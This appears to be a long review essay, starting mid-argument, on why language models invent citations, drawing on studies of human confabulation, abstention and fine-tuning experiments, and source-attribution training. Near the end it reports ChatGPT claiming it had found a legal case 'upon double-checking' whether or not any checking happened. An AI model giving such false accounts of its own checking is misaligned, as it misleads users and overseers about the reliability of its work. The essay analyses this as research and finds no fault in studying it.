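If an answer is more faithful than the average for that question, the program multiplies its extra credit for faithfulness by 1 + Z. Suppose two answers each earn 0.20 in extra credit, and 80% of the scores in each are faithful. If the model predicts 80% for the first, Z is 1 and the credit becomes 0.40. If it predicts 30% for the second, Z is 0.75 and the credit becomes 0.35.

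The table gives averages over ten sets of questions. Faithfulness ranges from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. The Brier score is the average squared difference between internal confidence and correctness, so lower is better.

| | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| with metacognitive feedback | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
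| Qwen3-8B, before training | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| with ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| with metacognitive feedback | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

The large gain in faithfulness came from only 2,000 trivia questions. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, even when prompted to express doubt faithfully. A second model can then turn the scores into hedged sentences with little loss.

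It's less clear that the self-judgments produced the gain. A prediction off by 50 percentage points reduces the credit by only an eighth, so the method comes close to doubling the credit for above-average faithfulness whatever the model predicts. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning can't show whether the gain came from the self-judgments or the larger credit, but adding a run that always doubled the credit would.

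Neither model lost accuracy compared with its untrained version, though Qwen did slightly worse than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Preserving accuracy depended on the choice of training questions. Liu and colleagues selected those on which the model rated its own faithfulness highest or lowest. With randomly chosen questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 55% to 23%.

This training is an imperfect test of the monitoring explanation because it improved more than monitoring. It also rewards right answers, and Llama's accuracy rose by ten points. Llama still got 59% of answers wrong, and faithful scores can help a user spot only the errors on which Llama's answers vary. Metacognitive feedback gave Llama better faithfulness than ordinary reinforcement learning did, but a worse Brier score.

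### What refusals cost

Developers can also train a model to abstain, as in the experiments that rewarded "I don't know". How many correct answers the model then withholds depends on how well it picks out the wrong ones.

In a made-up case, a model gets 60 of 100 requests right. After abstention training, it refuses 30 of the 40 it would have got wrong, but also 15 of the 60 it would have got right. This leaves 45 right answers, 10 errors and 45 refusals. The training loses one right answer for every two errors it removes, which is worthwhile if an error does more than half as much harm as a right answer does good. Refusing 45 requests at random would have left 33 right answers and 22 errors on average, and the improvement over those numbers comes from the model's self-assessment.

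Abstention loses fewer real references on obscure topics. Suppose that the model can produce a real reference for only 20 of 100 requests and refuses the same shares of real and invented references as before. It loses 5 real references and avoids 60 invented ones. But the user still gets 20 invented references and only 15 real ones, so abstaining at this rate would not be good enough.

Invented citations with prominent names may be the hardest to remove through refusal training, since the training by Cheang and colleagues worked poorly on errors that depended strongly on the subject's name.

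### New facts that damage old ones

Developers could instead try to teach the model the missing facts by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) linked fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts to more hallucination. According to *PRISM* (2026), hallucination increased as the model eventually learned those facts.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect and looked for its cause. They asked a model each question 20 times and kept those it consistently got right (known) or never got right (unknown). They then trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known before training. Its accuracy peaked at 93% after one or two passes through the data, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. A model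 trained only on known facts stayed at about 96%.

Two changes prevented most of the damage. The first was to update only the attention layers, which kept test accuracy at 93% but prevented the model from learning the new facts. The second was self-distillation, which saves a copy of the model after one pass through the known facts, then penalizes the model during further training for moving away from the copy's output probabilities. With self-distillation, the model learned almost as many new facts as before, and its test accuracy fell by only about 2 points.

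The cause matters because one popular explanation is a failure of self-monitoring. Training that rewards an answer to every question, including those the model can't answer, may teach it to guess. Another explanation is that new facts use up limited capacity. Kaplan and colleagues favor a third, that new facts interfere with similar old ones.

To compare the explanations, the researchers taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", a mix of Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. Accuracy on real places fell by 39 points with a million city-like names, but never by more than 4 with codes. Names that were part city-like and part code caused an intermediate drop. Neither guessing nor a simple shortage of capacity predicts this difference.

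Their explanation treats the network as a memory that links an internal representation k of each place to an output direction u for each country. If the model learns that Bergadena is in Greece, the score of country y for Milan changes by roughly

η · ⟨u_y, u_Greece − ū⟩ · ⟨k_Bergadena, k_Milan⟩

where η is the learning rate and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures how much the two places overlap, and it is larger for Bergadena than for a random code. Enough such changes can raise Greece above Italy as the answer for Milan.

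This is good evidence of damage at the object level, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning teaches models to guess. The test included only questions the model had been able to answer. A habit of guessing would show up on questions it had never been able to answer, where the right response is "I don't know".

It is also unclear whether the old facts are gone. In the equation, the link between Milan and Italy stays in the memory but a competing answer outscores it, which would be a recall failure. Kaplan and colleagues accept that failed recall may explain some errors. Asking the model to complete the original passages, as in Calderon and colleagues' test, would help show how many errors it explains. *PRISM* describes a related result by Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts made models give generic, plausible answers even when they had encoded the right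 ones.

References share surnames and title words, so training a model on new papers could impair its recall of papers it was trained on earlier. Nobody has tested this on citations, and these experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### From cure to cause

Search removes many errors, but that doesn't prove that failed recall caused them, because search both lets the model bypass recall and gives it something to compare its draft with. The model in the first section found no right source for 40 of 100 requests and flagged 10 of those, leaving 30 unflagged inventions. If search reduces the 30 to 6, the model might now find no right source for only 8 requests and still flag a quarter of them, or it might find none for 20 and flag 14. Both cases leave 6 unflagged inventions, so counting them can't show which one occurred.

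Even a repair that fixed only recall or only self-monitoring would not show which failure caused the invented citations, because every unflagged invention involves both failures and fixing either one prevents it. For example, a perfect external check would remove even the inventions about papers the model's weights never stored.

Repairs that bring in no outside information, such as thinking or abstention training, are more informative because they can succeed only if the network contains information they can use. But abstention training may create the reliability signal it depends on, so researchers would have to probe for that signal before and after training.

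A failed repair can also mislead. GPT-5-nano kept its bad links despite having a working check, so someone who saw only its final answers might have concluded that monitoring wasn't the problem. If GPT-5-nano had been unable to spot bad links by itself, it would still have needed a better monitor, but the monitor would have had no effect until the model also learned to act on the results.

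## What studies of human confabulation found

Doctors face a similar diagnostic problem with patients who confabulate in the clinical sense, making false statements without intending to deceive. When asked about yesterday, some patients with damaged memory say they can't remember, while others describe events that never happened. Neurologists have been trying to explain this difference for over a century.

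Confabulation is typical of Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder that follows a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), usually in heavy drinkers. It also occurs after damage to the frontal lobes, for instance from a burst aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery, which connects the left and right arteries at the front of the brain.

Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes C, a 61-year-old man with Korsakoff's syndrome who drank a bottle of whisky a day. In a London hospital in the early 2000s, C gave the year as 1976 and his age as 42. After about ten weeks on the ward, he said he had been there for two days but had visited before on "previous projects". He said his brother, who visited him every week, had emigrated. C's IQ was 90, not far below the estimated 101 before his illness. He got full marks when tested on facts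 about his childhood and zero on recent facts about his life. A scan showed shrinkage in his frontal lobes.

C also said he had been working as an aircraft technician the year before, which had been true 30 years earlier. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) reports that in most confabulations, as in this one, the patient presents a habit or an often repeated event as one particular event. Fewer than 5% of the confabulations in their studies were bizarre. One of their patients, MG, told the radiologist while waiting for a brain scan that he had come to the hospital only to accompany a friend. He said the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and had sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist did not suspect this.

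Researchers disagree about how often confabulations draw on real events. Schnider (2003) writes that spontaneous confabulations can nearly always be traced to real events. Hirstein (2009), in *Introduction*, replies that many confabulations, even in Korsakoff's syndrome, match no memory and that patients make them up on the spot.

### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1901 the German neurologist Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished confabulations that cover an embarrassing gap in memory from more dreamlike ones. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* recounts that Kopelman later introduced the terms most researchers now use. Provoked confabulations are responses to questions or memory tests, and spontaneous ones come without prompting.

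Schnider used a stricter definition of spontaneous confabulation, which required patients to confabulate without a trigger, seem convinced, and sometimes act on what they said. A 58-year-old woman believed she was at home and had to feed her baby, but her child was over 30 years old. A dentist repeatedly left the hospital because he thought patients were waiting at his clinic. Schnider measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words and ideas people added when they recalled a list or a story.

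The two kinds of confabulation were independent, each occurring without the other. Patients who produced more provoked confabulations also recalled more words correctly and did better at listing words quickly. Schnider interprets these confabulations as a side effect of recalling more. In Nelson and Narens's terms, such patients may have a lower threshold for answering. Healthy people also confabulate when pressed for details of a holiday they half remember, so a provoked confabulation doesn't necessarily mean that a checking mechanism is damaged.

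Dalla Barba and La Corte object that the distinction leaves a number of confabulations unclassified. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes four categories. The most common, "momentary" confabulation, consists of false answers in conversation. Only a fairly small share of the patients who give such answers also confuse the past with the present, as the dentist did.

### Amnesic patients who don't confabulate

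Many people with severe amnesia never confabulate. Hirstein describes patients with intact frontal lobes but damage to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories, or to other parts of the temporal lobes. These patients freely admit that they can't remember. Schnider compared spontaneous confabulators with other patients whose amnesia was about as severe. The confabulators mostly had damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, on the underside of the frontal lobes, or to areas connected with it. None of the other patients had damage to the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex.

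The same person can also stop confabulating and remain amnesic. Kopelman's patient F confabulated profusely when she entered hospital but had stopped within about a month. After three months without alcohol, her IQ was 115 but her memory score was still below 50, on a scale where 100 is average. Schnider followed eight spontaneous confabulators for up to five years. Seven stopped confabulating and six remained amnesic, so at least five stopped confabulating but remained amnesic.

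Poor memory is therefore not sufficient for confabulation, and it is less clear whether it is necessary. All of Schnider's confabulators failed common memory tests, especially after a delay, but some scored normally on a simple picture-recognition test.

Researchers also disagree about the role of the hippocampus in confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte call it uncontroversial that patients who have lost both hippocampi completely are amnesic but don't confabulate. They cite a review of 79 confabulators, none of whom had hippocampal damage, and conclude that a working hippocampus generates the confabulations. Schnider rejects this because some of the patients his group studied confabulated despite very extensive hippocampal damage.

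The dispute affects what we can infer from amnesic patients who admit that they can't remember. The usual interpretation is that their memory has failed but their self-monitoring still works. If Dalla Barba and La Corte are right, some of these patients may retrieve nothing at all and so have no false memories to reject, which would make their admissions weaker evidence of working self-monitoring. Schnider's matched comparisons are more convincing on this point, because his confabulating and non-confabulating patients were about equally bad at recognizing repeated pictures.

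Frontal damage isn't sufficient either. Only a minority of people with a typical orbitofrontal lesion confuse reality for long, and Schnider doesn't know why.

### Faulty search and checking

Morris Moscovitch, Paul Burgess and Tim Shallice, and Asaf Gilboa have proposed versions of the idea that confabulators search their memory badly and fail to check what they find. A question about last Christmas might bring back a memory of Christmas in 1975. Most people would notice the mistake, but a confabulator reports that memory as the answer.

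This theory fits the location of the damage. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of patient studies, links confabulation to damage in the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. It traces the idea that this region guides retrieval to studies of patients who confabulate. In some groups of patients, those who confabulated more also did worse on tests of executive functions such as planning and holding back a response. In a few patients, the two problems improved together.

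Schnider found no such difference between his confabulators and equally amnesic patients who didn't confabulate. But standard executive tests, such as sorting cards by a changing rule, don't measure how well someone checks a memory. Gilboa and colleagues used a more direct test, in which patients had to distinguish items they had seen from very similar ones. Their confabulators failed both this test and the picture task Schnider had designed to test his theory. Schnider argues that the two tasks involve different brain processes, but accepts that both faults may contribute in some patients.

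### Memories that don't belong to the present

Schnider proposes that remembering always activates some memories that are irrelevant to the present, and a healthy brain suppresses them. In people who confabulate spontaneously, this suppression fails, so an old duty feels like a current one.

To test this, he showed people a long series of pictures, some more than once, and asked them to point out the repeats. Anyone could succeed in this first run by saying "yes" to whatever looked familiar. An hour later, he showed the same pictures in a different order and told people to forget the first run and point out only repeats within the second. Every picture now looked familiar, so people had to sense whether they had seen it in this run or only in the earlier one.

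Healthy people and amnesic patients who didn't confabulate did about as well as before. False alarms increased more in every spontaneous confabulator than in any member of the other two groups.

A longer version had four runs, separated by 1, 5 and 30 minutes, with 28 repeats to detect in each run and 52 chances to raise a false alarm. Confabulators should have missed more repeats than other amnesic patients if their new memories were too weak to compete with old ones. If they couldn't suppress old memories, their false alarms should have increased from run to run. The two amnesic groups missed similar numbers of repeats, and only the confabulators' false alarms rose steeply. When patients stopped confabulating, their performance on the task returned to normal.

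Recordings of brain activity in healthy people suggest that the filter works very early. Their brain responses to pictures they had to reject differed from their other responses after 200–300 milliseconds, while activity linked to recognition came after about 400–600. Schnider concludes that the brain sorts a memory as current or not before the person recognizes what it is. This would explain why arguing with a confabulator rarely helps. One patient in Berne admitted that the view from his window didn't look like Bordeaux, but answered, "I am not crazy, I know that I am in Bordeaux!" Such a filter would act before the confidence check in Nelson and Narens's account.

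This theory of spontaneous confabulation has the best experimental support, although much of it comes from Schnider's own group. The task doesn't predict provoked confabulation, and it can miss the problem in patients who remember nothing from the first run. It may also work less well when researchers choose patients by the cause of their brain damage instead of matching them for severity of amnesia.

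### Confusion about sources and about time

Marcia Johnson and colleagues attribute confabulation to poor source monitoring, in which people misjudge where a memory came from. Someone who has only imagined phoning a friend may later remember the call as real.

Several researchers have found that spontaneous confabulators mistake the sources of their memories, but people who neither confabulate nor have amnesia can do so too. Schnider reports that tests of source memory, including those Johnson and two colleagues used in 1997, did not distinguish confabulating patients from others. He suggests that source errors may be a result of confabulation rather than its cause. If the brain doesn't filter out a passing thought, it may store the thought as something that happened, and the patient will later get its source wrong.

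Rehabilitation research offers some support for Johnson's view. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, treated patients became better at telling whether information had come from the therapist or from themselves, while patients on a waiting list didn't improve until they had the treatment too. But the trial was small, and the patients' recall also improved, so the results can't show that better source monitoring reduced their confabulation.

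Gianfranco Dalla Barba attributes confabulation to a distortion of temporal consciousness, which places events in one's own past, present or future. He distinguishes this from knowing consciousness, which covers impersonal facts. He thinks patients with severe hippocampal amnesia have lost temporal consciousness, while confabulators still have it in distorted form. His evidence is that confabulators make similar errors about what they did yesterday, where they are now and what they will do tomorrow. He and his colleagues have reported this pattern in 20 patients with various lesions.

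Schnider considers this idea compatible with his own but objects that nobody has proposed an experiment to test it. The idea also describes which questions patients get wrong better than it explains why they don't notice their errors.

### Hirstein's two phases

Hirstein combines these ideas in a more general, two-phase account. First, damage to memory or perception produces a false or unsupported thought. Then the brain's executive processes fail to reject it. A person with only the first kind of damage would admit the problem and seek help. Langdon, in *Confabulation and delusion*, summarizes the two phases as a knowledge error and a checking error, and notes that Hirstein considers the checking error common to all forms of confabulation.

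By Hirstein's definition, people confabulate when they confidently claim and believe something ill-grounded, and don't know it is ill-grounded although they should. The claim doesn't have to be false. If a patient who has given the wrong day four times happens to say "Tuesday" on a Tuesday, Hirstein would still be inclined to call it a confabulation.

Hirstein applies the account beyond memory, to people with Anton's syndrome, who are at least partly blind but insist that they can see, and to paralysed patients who deny that they are paralysed. Since patients can be of sound mind in other respects, he suggests that people may have several monitors, each responsible for only some kinds of thought, and no general one.

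According to Metapsychology's review of Hirstein's book *Brain Fiction*, the theory has "a stage too many", because some confabulations don't require both failures. Schnider's findings partly support this objection. If healthy brains constantly bring up irrelevant memories, a broken filter could cause confabulation without any damage at the first stage. But an unsuitable memory still has to come up before the filter can fail to reject it, so a confabulation can involve two errors even when the patient has only one kind of damage.

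### Confabulation about general knowledge

Most of this research concerns people's own lives, but a citation is closer to general knowledge. *Distorted Temporal Consciousness and Preserved Knowing Consciousness in Confabulation* (La Corte, George and colleagues, 2011) describes a patient, TA, who confabulated about the personal past, present and future but not about impersonal facts. Dalla Barba and La Corte report that confabulators usually retain knowledge of such facts fairly well.

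An exception is AB, an earlier patient of Kopelman's who had Korsakoff's syndrome and cancer. The cancer may have made her confabulation worse. Kopelman compared AB and C with two healthy people and two patients he classed as non-confabulating: D, who had damage to both temporal lobes, and E, who had damage to the frontal lobes. Higher scores mean more confabulated answers, and people shouldn't be able to answer the "don't know" questions.

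| Type of question | C | AB | D (temporal) | E (frontal) | Healthy average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal facts | 7 | 4.8 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Personal events | 11 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Time and place | 9 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 7.8 | 1 | 0 | 5.0 |
| "Don't know", personal events | 5 | 7.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.0 |
| "Don't know", general knowledge | 1 | 1.3 | 0 | 2 | 2.0 |

On general knowledge, the healthy people scored higher than C, so the score must include ordinary mistakes. C thought that the Pope and Marilyn Monroe had both been assassinated, which Kopelman calls an understandable error. AB's score is the only one above the healthy average, and two people are a small group for comparison. A false story about one's own brother is easy to recognize as a confabulation, but a wrong answer about history could come from anyone. (E's scores show that the label can be uncertain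 for personal questions too, since this supposedly non-confabulating patient matched C on two of them.)

The "don't know" questions about general knowledge most closely resemble a request for a paper that nobody has written. C said that Monroe's father had been a chauffeur, but neither C nor AB scored above the healthy average on these questions. Schnider asked about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" and "What is a waterknube?" Confabulators were no more likely to answer than amnesic patients who didn't confabulate. He takes this as evidence against the old idea that confabulators invent things to fill gaps in memory, at least when the confabulation is spontaneous.

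## Whether the two-level account fits a system without episodic memory

The patients in these studies had damaged memories of their own lives, whereas a language model has no episodic memory and can't recall reading any of the scholarly works in its training data. If checking a citation requires that kind of recall, a model that invents one hasn't failed to monitor itself, because it has no memories of reading to monitor.

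### Remembering and knowing

The psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished episodic from semantic memory in 1972, though he later conceded that the idea was not original (Tulving, 1987, *This Week's Citation Classic*). Semantic memory is general knowledge, such as the capital of Australia. Episodic memory is memory of events that happened to the person at a particular place and time.

In his later work, Tulving distinguishes episodic from semantic memory less by the type of information than by the experience of retrieving it. *Episodic Memory* (Tulving, 2002) describes remembering as a kind of mental time travel, in which people re-experience an event as part of their own past. Tulving thinks probably only humans can do this. People can also know facts about their past without remembering them, such as where they were born. An observer often can't tell remembering from knowing. Someone who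 correctly picks out a word from a list they studied may remember seeing it there or may just know that it was on the list.

A marketing scholar could likewise remember reading Fader, Hardie and Lee's article on a train, or could simply know that the article exists.

A language model's weights contain no record of reading. Each batch of training text slightly changes numbers that other texts have also changed, and nothing in the weights records which text caused which change. The weights can store a passage along with the title and author printed above it, but the title and author are stored as more text, not as a record of reading the passage.

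Tracing an answer back to its training document is a research problem. In *DataDignity* (2026), Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier trained models on a collection that included 3,537 made-up encyclopedia articles, then tested software that ranks the articles by how well they support a given answer. The software needs access to the articles, which a chatbot without search doesn't have.

A model's context window holds the text of the current conversation, including the user's messages and the model's replies, in order and labeled by author. This is the closest thing the model has to episodic memory, but it starts when the conversation starts, so it contains no record of training.

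### The objection in four steps

The case against applying the two-level account to citations runs as follows:

1. A citation claims that a piece of information came from a particular source.
2. People can check such a claim against their memory of reading the source.
3. A language model has no memory of reading anything.
4. So when it invents a citation, there was nothing for it to check, and "failed self-monitoring" describes the failure of an ability it couldn't have had.

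The third step is right about the weights, but the first step combines several claims. A sentence that credits a finding to a 2010 article implies that the article exists and that it reports the finding. It may also suggest that the writer learned of the finding there. Only this last claim is about the writer's own history, and an invented citation is already false because the article does not exist. The objection works only if checking whether a work exists requires a memory of reading it.

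### The feeling of knowing

Psychologists have studied how people monitor their general knowledge since the 1960s. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, asked people general questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. When they couldn't recall an answer, they predicted whether they would recognize it, and then took a multiple-choice test. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, the predictions were fairly accurate, and the task didn't require anyone to remember learning the answers.

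Later work found the ability to be modest. In *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning*, Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) had 32 students answer questions until each had missed 21, then rank the missed questions by how likely they were to recognize the answer. The gamma correlation between rank and recognition was 0.29, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Ignoring ties, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. Published values for language models are mostly higher, but the students had the harder task of judging only questions they had missed.

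Nelson and colleagues also told the students that they had missed every question in the ranking, because people tend to have too strong a feeling of knowing about questions they have answered wrongly. An invented citation is the same kind of error.

The feeling of knowing seems to come from the attempt to recall. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, proposes that people try to retrieve the answer and judge by how much comes to mind, correct or not, rather than inspecting their memory directly. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, tested this with questions that differed in how readily they brought answers to mind and in how often those answers were right. Questions that brought more answers to mind produced a stronger feeling of knowing, regardless of whether people later recognized the right answer. *The relationship between feelings-of-knowing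 and partial knowledge for general knowledge questions*, an experiment with 26 people, found that the feeling predicted recognition only when people had some correct partial knowledge.

This process requires no episodes, and a network could in principle do something similar with what it recalls and be misled in the same way. A request for papers on RFM analysis brings up real authors, a real journal and half of a real title. If a model judged its knowledge by how much it recalled, it would wrongly conclude that it knew the paper. Claude 3.5 Haiku's response to Andrej Karpathy's name looks like an example, since the model treated familiarity with the name as knowledge of his papers.

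### A paper's existence is an ordinary fact

People don't need episodic memory to know who wrote a paper or to doubt a citation. Someone can know that Fader, Hardie and Lee wrote an article on RFM analysis in the same way they know the name of a band's bassist. Librarians know of thousands of books they have never opened, and scholars cite many works they no longer remember first reading. They can still often tell that a title sounds wrong, or that they would have heard of a textbook if a well-known author had written it.

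The objection is stronger for obscure works. If someone has never heard of a paper that has been cited only three times, that is little evidence against its existence, while a memory of holding the paper would settle the question. A model can't have such a memory, but neither can a person who hasn't read the paper, and the sensible response for both is to say they aren't sure.

Even without episodic memory, a model may have something to monitor when it writes a reference. GPT-4's answers to questions about titles it had generated separated real works from invented ones with an AUROC of nearly 0.9, though it had no record of having read any of them.

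### Teaching a model where its facts came from

Researchers have also tried to give models the information they lack about where their knowledge came from. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document an identifier and trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model to produce that identifier.

Their 100,000 documents were about fictional people. One document says that Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams and gives facts about three other people. Its identifier, "bro-goo-aus-joh", combines the first three letters of each of the four surnames. The researchers trained the model on all the documents, then used half of them to train it to answer questions with a citation. They then asked about the other half, so the model had to use links between facts and identifiers that it had learned only in the first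 stage of training.

When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model was poor at citing documents it hadn't practiced on. When the identifier appeared after every sentence, the model got 88.8% of answers right and ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those, so it gave both a right answer and the right source about 42% of the time. A single identifier at the end also worked reasonably well if the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it.

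The surnames gave the model a hint, since a question about Lora Johnston suggests an identifier containing "joh". But with random eight-digit identifiers, which give no hint, the model still ranked the right document first for 39.8% of its correct answers, so it must have learned real links between facts and documents.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, moved to real text, including Wikipedia and scientific papers, and used titles as identifiers. Just adding the title to each document helped little. "Active indexing", which adds generated questions and answers that practice going from title to fact and from fact to title, worked better. Knowing which paper reported a finding is evidently separate from knowing the finding itself, since the share of citations that named the right paper rose from 2.4% to 32.6% for a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about scientific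 papers, while the score for its answers barely changed, from 65.7 to 66.6.

GPT-4.1 shows the same separation. It scored 93 out of 100 on the answers and 0 on naming the paper, though it also graded the answers. The naming test was a little strict, because it accepted only the paper the question came from, even if another paper supported the answer.

Another test used fictional documents that the 7-billion-parameter model couldn't have seen before the experiment. The table shows how often the model's first choice was the right title, depending on what the prompt contained.

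| Training | Whole document | Part of the document | Question and correct answer | Question and the model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title added to the document | 27.0% | 5.8% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| The same, with more repetition | 74.6% | 10.6% | 6.6% | 6.0% |
| Active indexing | 95.2% | 72.8% | 66.4% | 54.2% |

The second row resembles the recall failures in WikiProfile. After more repetition, the model could usually produce a document's title when given the whole text, so the weights linked most documents to their titles. But it almost never produced the title when given a single fact from the document, which is what a person asking for a citation normally starts with.

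Guessing a title that resembles the answer doesn't explain the third row. In over 90% of cases, at least one other title was closer in meaning to the question and answer than the right title. Even where the right title was a poor match, about 40% of the model's citations were correct.

These experiments answer part of the objection by showing that weights can store where a fact came from. But this is still semantic memory. The model has learned that a fact goes with a title, much as a student learns that a quotation comes from *Hamlet*, but it doesn't remember reading the document.

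Neither experiment shows that this training stops a model from inventing references, because both groups made invention impossible by restricting the trained models' output to identifiers of real documents. A wrong citation then names a real document that may not support the claim. Even after active indexing, about two-thirds of citations did not match the right paper. Readers could find such errors harder to spot than a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. The method also suits facts with one source better than common knowledge. Each of Khalifa and colleagues' fictional facts appeared in one document (apart from reshuffled copies), but thousands of texts state that Paris is the capital of France, and no single one of them taught it to the model.

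### Telling its own words from the user's

During a conversation, a model does have a record of where information came from. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested whether models can use this record. They adapted a task from research on human reality monitoring, the ability to tell what one imagined from what one perceived.

The test used pairs of related words. In half of the trials, the model received both words and had to copy the second. In the other half, it received only the first and had to supply the second itself. It also rated how related the words were. It then said whether the second word was "external" (given) or "internal" (its own) and rated its confidence from 1 to 6.

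The six models were Gemma 3 in 12B and 27B sizes, a version of each trained to tolerate compression, Llama 3.3 70B, and Llama 4 16×17B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. The researchers arranged the task in three ways:

- In the single-turn arrangement, the model did everything for one word pair in a single reply.
- In the trial chain, it did the same steps in successive messages, with the earlier ones still in view.
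- In the episodic chain, it first worked through 10 or 20 word pairs, half of them with given words. Only then did it answer questions about where each second word had come from. In half of these conversations, it also received feedback on whether it was right.

In the first two arrangements, every model identified all of its own words, but a model that always answered "internal" would do the same. Gemma 3 12B called about half of the given words its own in the trial chain. Llama 3.3 70B did much better, correctly identifying 94% of given words in a single turn and all of them in the trial chain.

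Some errors on given words began with miscopying. In the single-turn arrangement, Gemma 3 12B wrote something other than the given word in 63% of trials. If it then called the word its own, it was arguably correct. In the 53 trials where it copied the word correctly, it identified the source every time. But miscopying doesn't explain its poor result in the trial chain, where it copied 129 of 144 words correctly and identified the source of only 54% of those.

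After the delay, the results were much worse. The averages below cover 4,800 conversations, and guessing would give 50%.

| | Own words | Given words |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 38% | 76% |
| With feedback | 57% | 57% |
| All conversations | 48% | 66% |

Without feedback, the models tended to answer "external" for both given words and their own. They gave that answer for 76% of given words and 62% of their own, so their higher accuracy on given words mostly reflects this bias. The compression-trained Gemma 27B attributed all of its own words to the user in nearly all of its conversations without feedback. Once the researchers corrected for such biases, most models' ability to tell the two sources apart was close to zero.

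Llama 3.3 70B was the exception. Without feedback, it scored a d′ of about 2 in the shorter conversations. A model with that score and no preference for either answer would be right roughly 84% of the time. Gemma 3 12B did worse than chance with feedback. Consistently wrong answers require some information about the source, so Gemma had a usable signal and seems to have applied it backwards.

Confidence did not predict whether these answers were right. Across the delayed tests, average confidence on the six-point scale differed by 0.001 points between right and wrong answers. With feedback, Llama 3.3 70B became slightly more accurate in the shorter conversations, but its confidence was higher for wrong answers than for right ones (AUROC 0.34). Ranjan and colleagues attribute the low AUROC to differences in confidence between the model's own words and words it was given. Among given words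 alone, its confidence had become more informative.

In studies with similar word pairs, people do well above chance but often mistake words they imagined for words they saw. The models err in the same direction when they get no feedback. The explanations may differ, because a person has to reconstruct the source from a faded memory, whereas a model can in principle look back at a transcript that shows who wrote each word.

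That assumes the transcript was still in the model's context. The researchers ran the models with the default context length of their software, Ollama, which has often been only a few thousand tokens. If a conversation exceeded it, the earliest word pairs would have been cut, and the models would have been guessing about text they no longer had. Llama 3.3 70B's good results suggest that this can't be the whole explanation, unless its default was longer. Reporting the length of each conversation, or repeating the test with a longer context, would settle this.

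The experiment also didn't directly test citations. It used single words, and none of the models was a frontier system. The record was in the context window, so the results don't show what a model can determine about material in its weights. They do suggest that a record of origin is not enough, because a model also has to use it. In a long chat about a literature review, a model might invent a reference early on and later treat it as one the user supplied. Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to do by replacing the word pairs with references.

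Networks may also carry a coarser signal about where an answer came from. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) found that a linear probe can reliably predict whether an answer came mainly from the prompt or from the weights. If models can use that signal, a chatbot with search could mark each reference as found or recalled, and readers would know which to check first.

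### Bullshit and role play

Some philosophers and computer scientists reject the two-level account for more general reasons. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit*, Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They argue that a model is built to produce text that looks human, and that it writes true and false sentences in the same way. On their view, an invented citation is not a malfunction, and calling it a failure of memory or self-monitoring wrongly suggests that the model was trying to get the reference right.

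The procedure for writing a reference supports them, since nothing in it represents whether the work exists.

Whether truth affects a model's output is partly an empirical question. The features for known and unknown names track familiarity, which is only loosely related to truth, and they don't imply concern for truth in the human sense. Still, they reflect something about the model's knowledge and affect whether it answers, which is enough for monitoring and control as Nelson and Narens define them. The bullshit account also doesn't predict which references a model will invent, or explain why repeated questions can separate most invented references from real ones.

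*Role play with large language models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) suggests treating a chatbot as a system that plays a character. The character may be a helpful expert who knows the literature and would provide sources when asked. ChatGPT's claim to have found the *Varghese* case "upon double-checking" is the kind of thing a conscientious assistant would say, whether or not any checking happened.

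This is a good reason to distrust what models say about their own thinking. It also fits the finding that stated confidence is a worse guide to correctness than token probabilities, because stated confidence may reflect how sure the character would sound. But self-monitoring still matters. To play a careful librarian convincingly, the network must decline to name a book when it can't recall a suitable one, and it can do that selectively only if it has some signal that distinguishes those cases. Without one, a more cautious character will refuse answerable and unanswerable requests alike.

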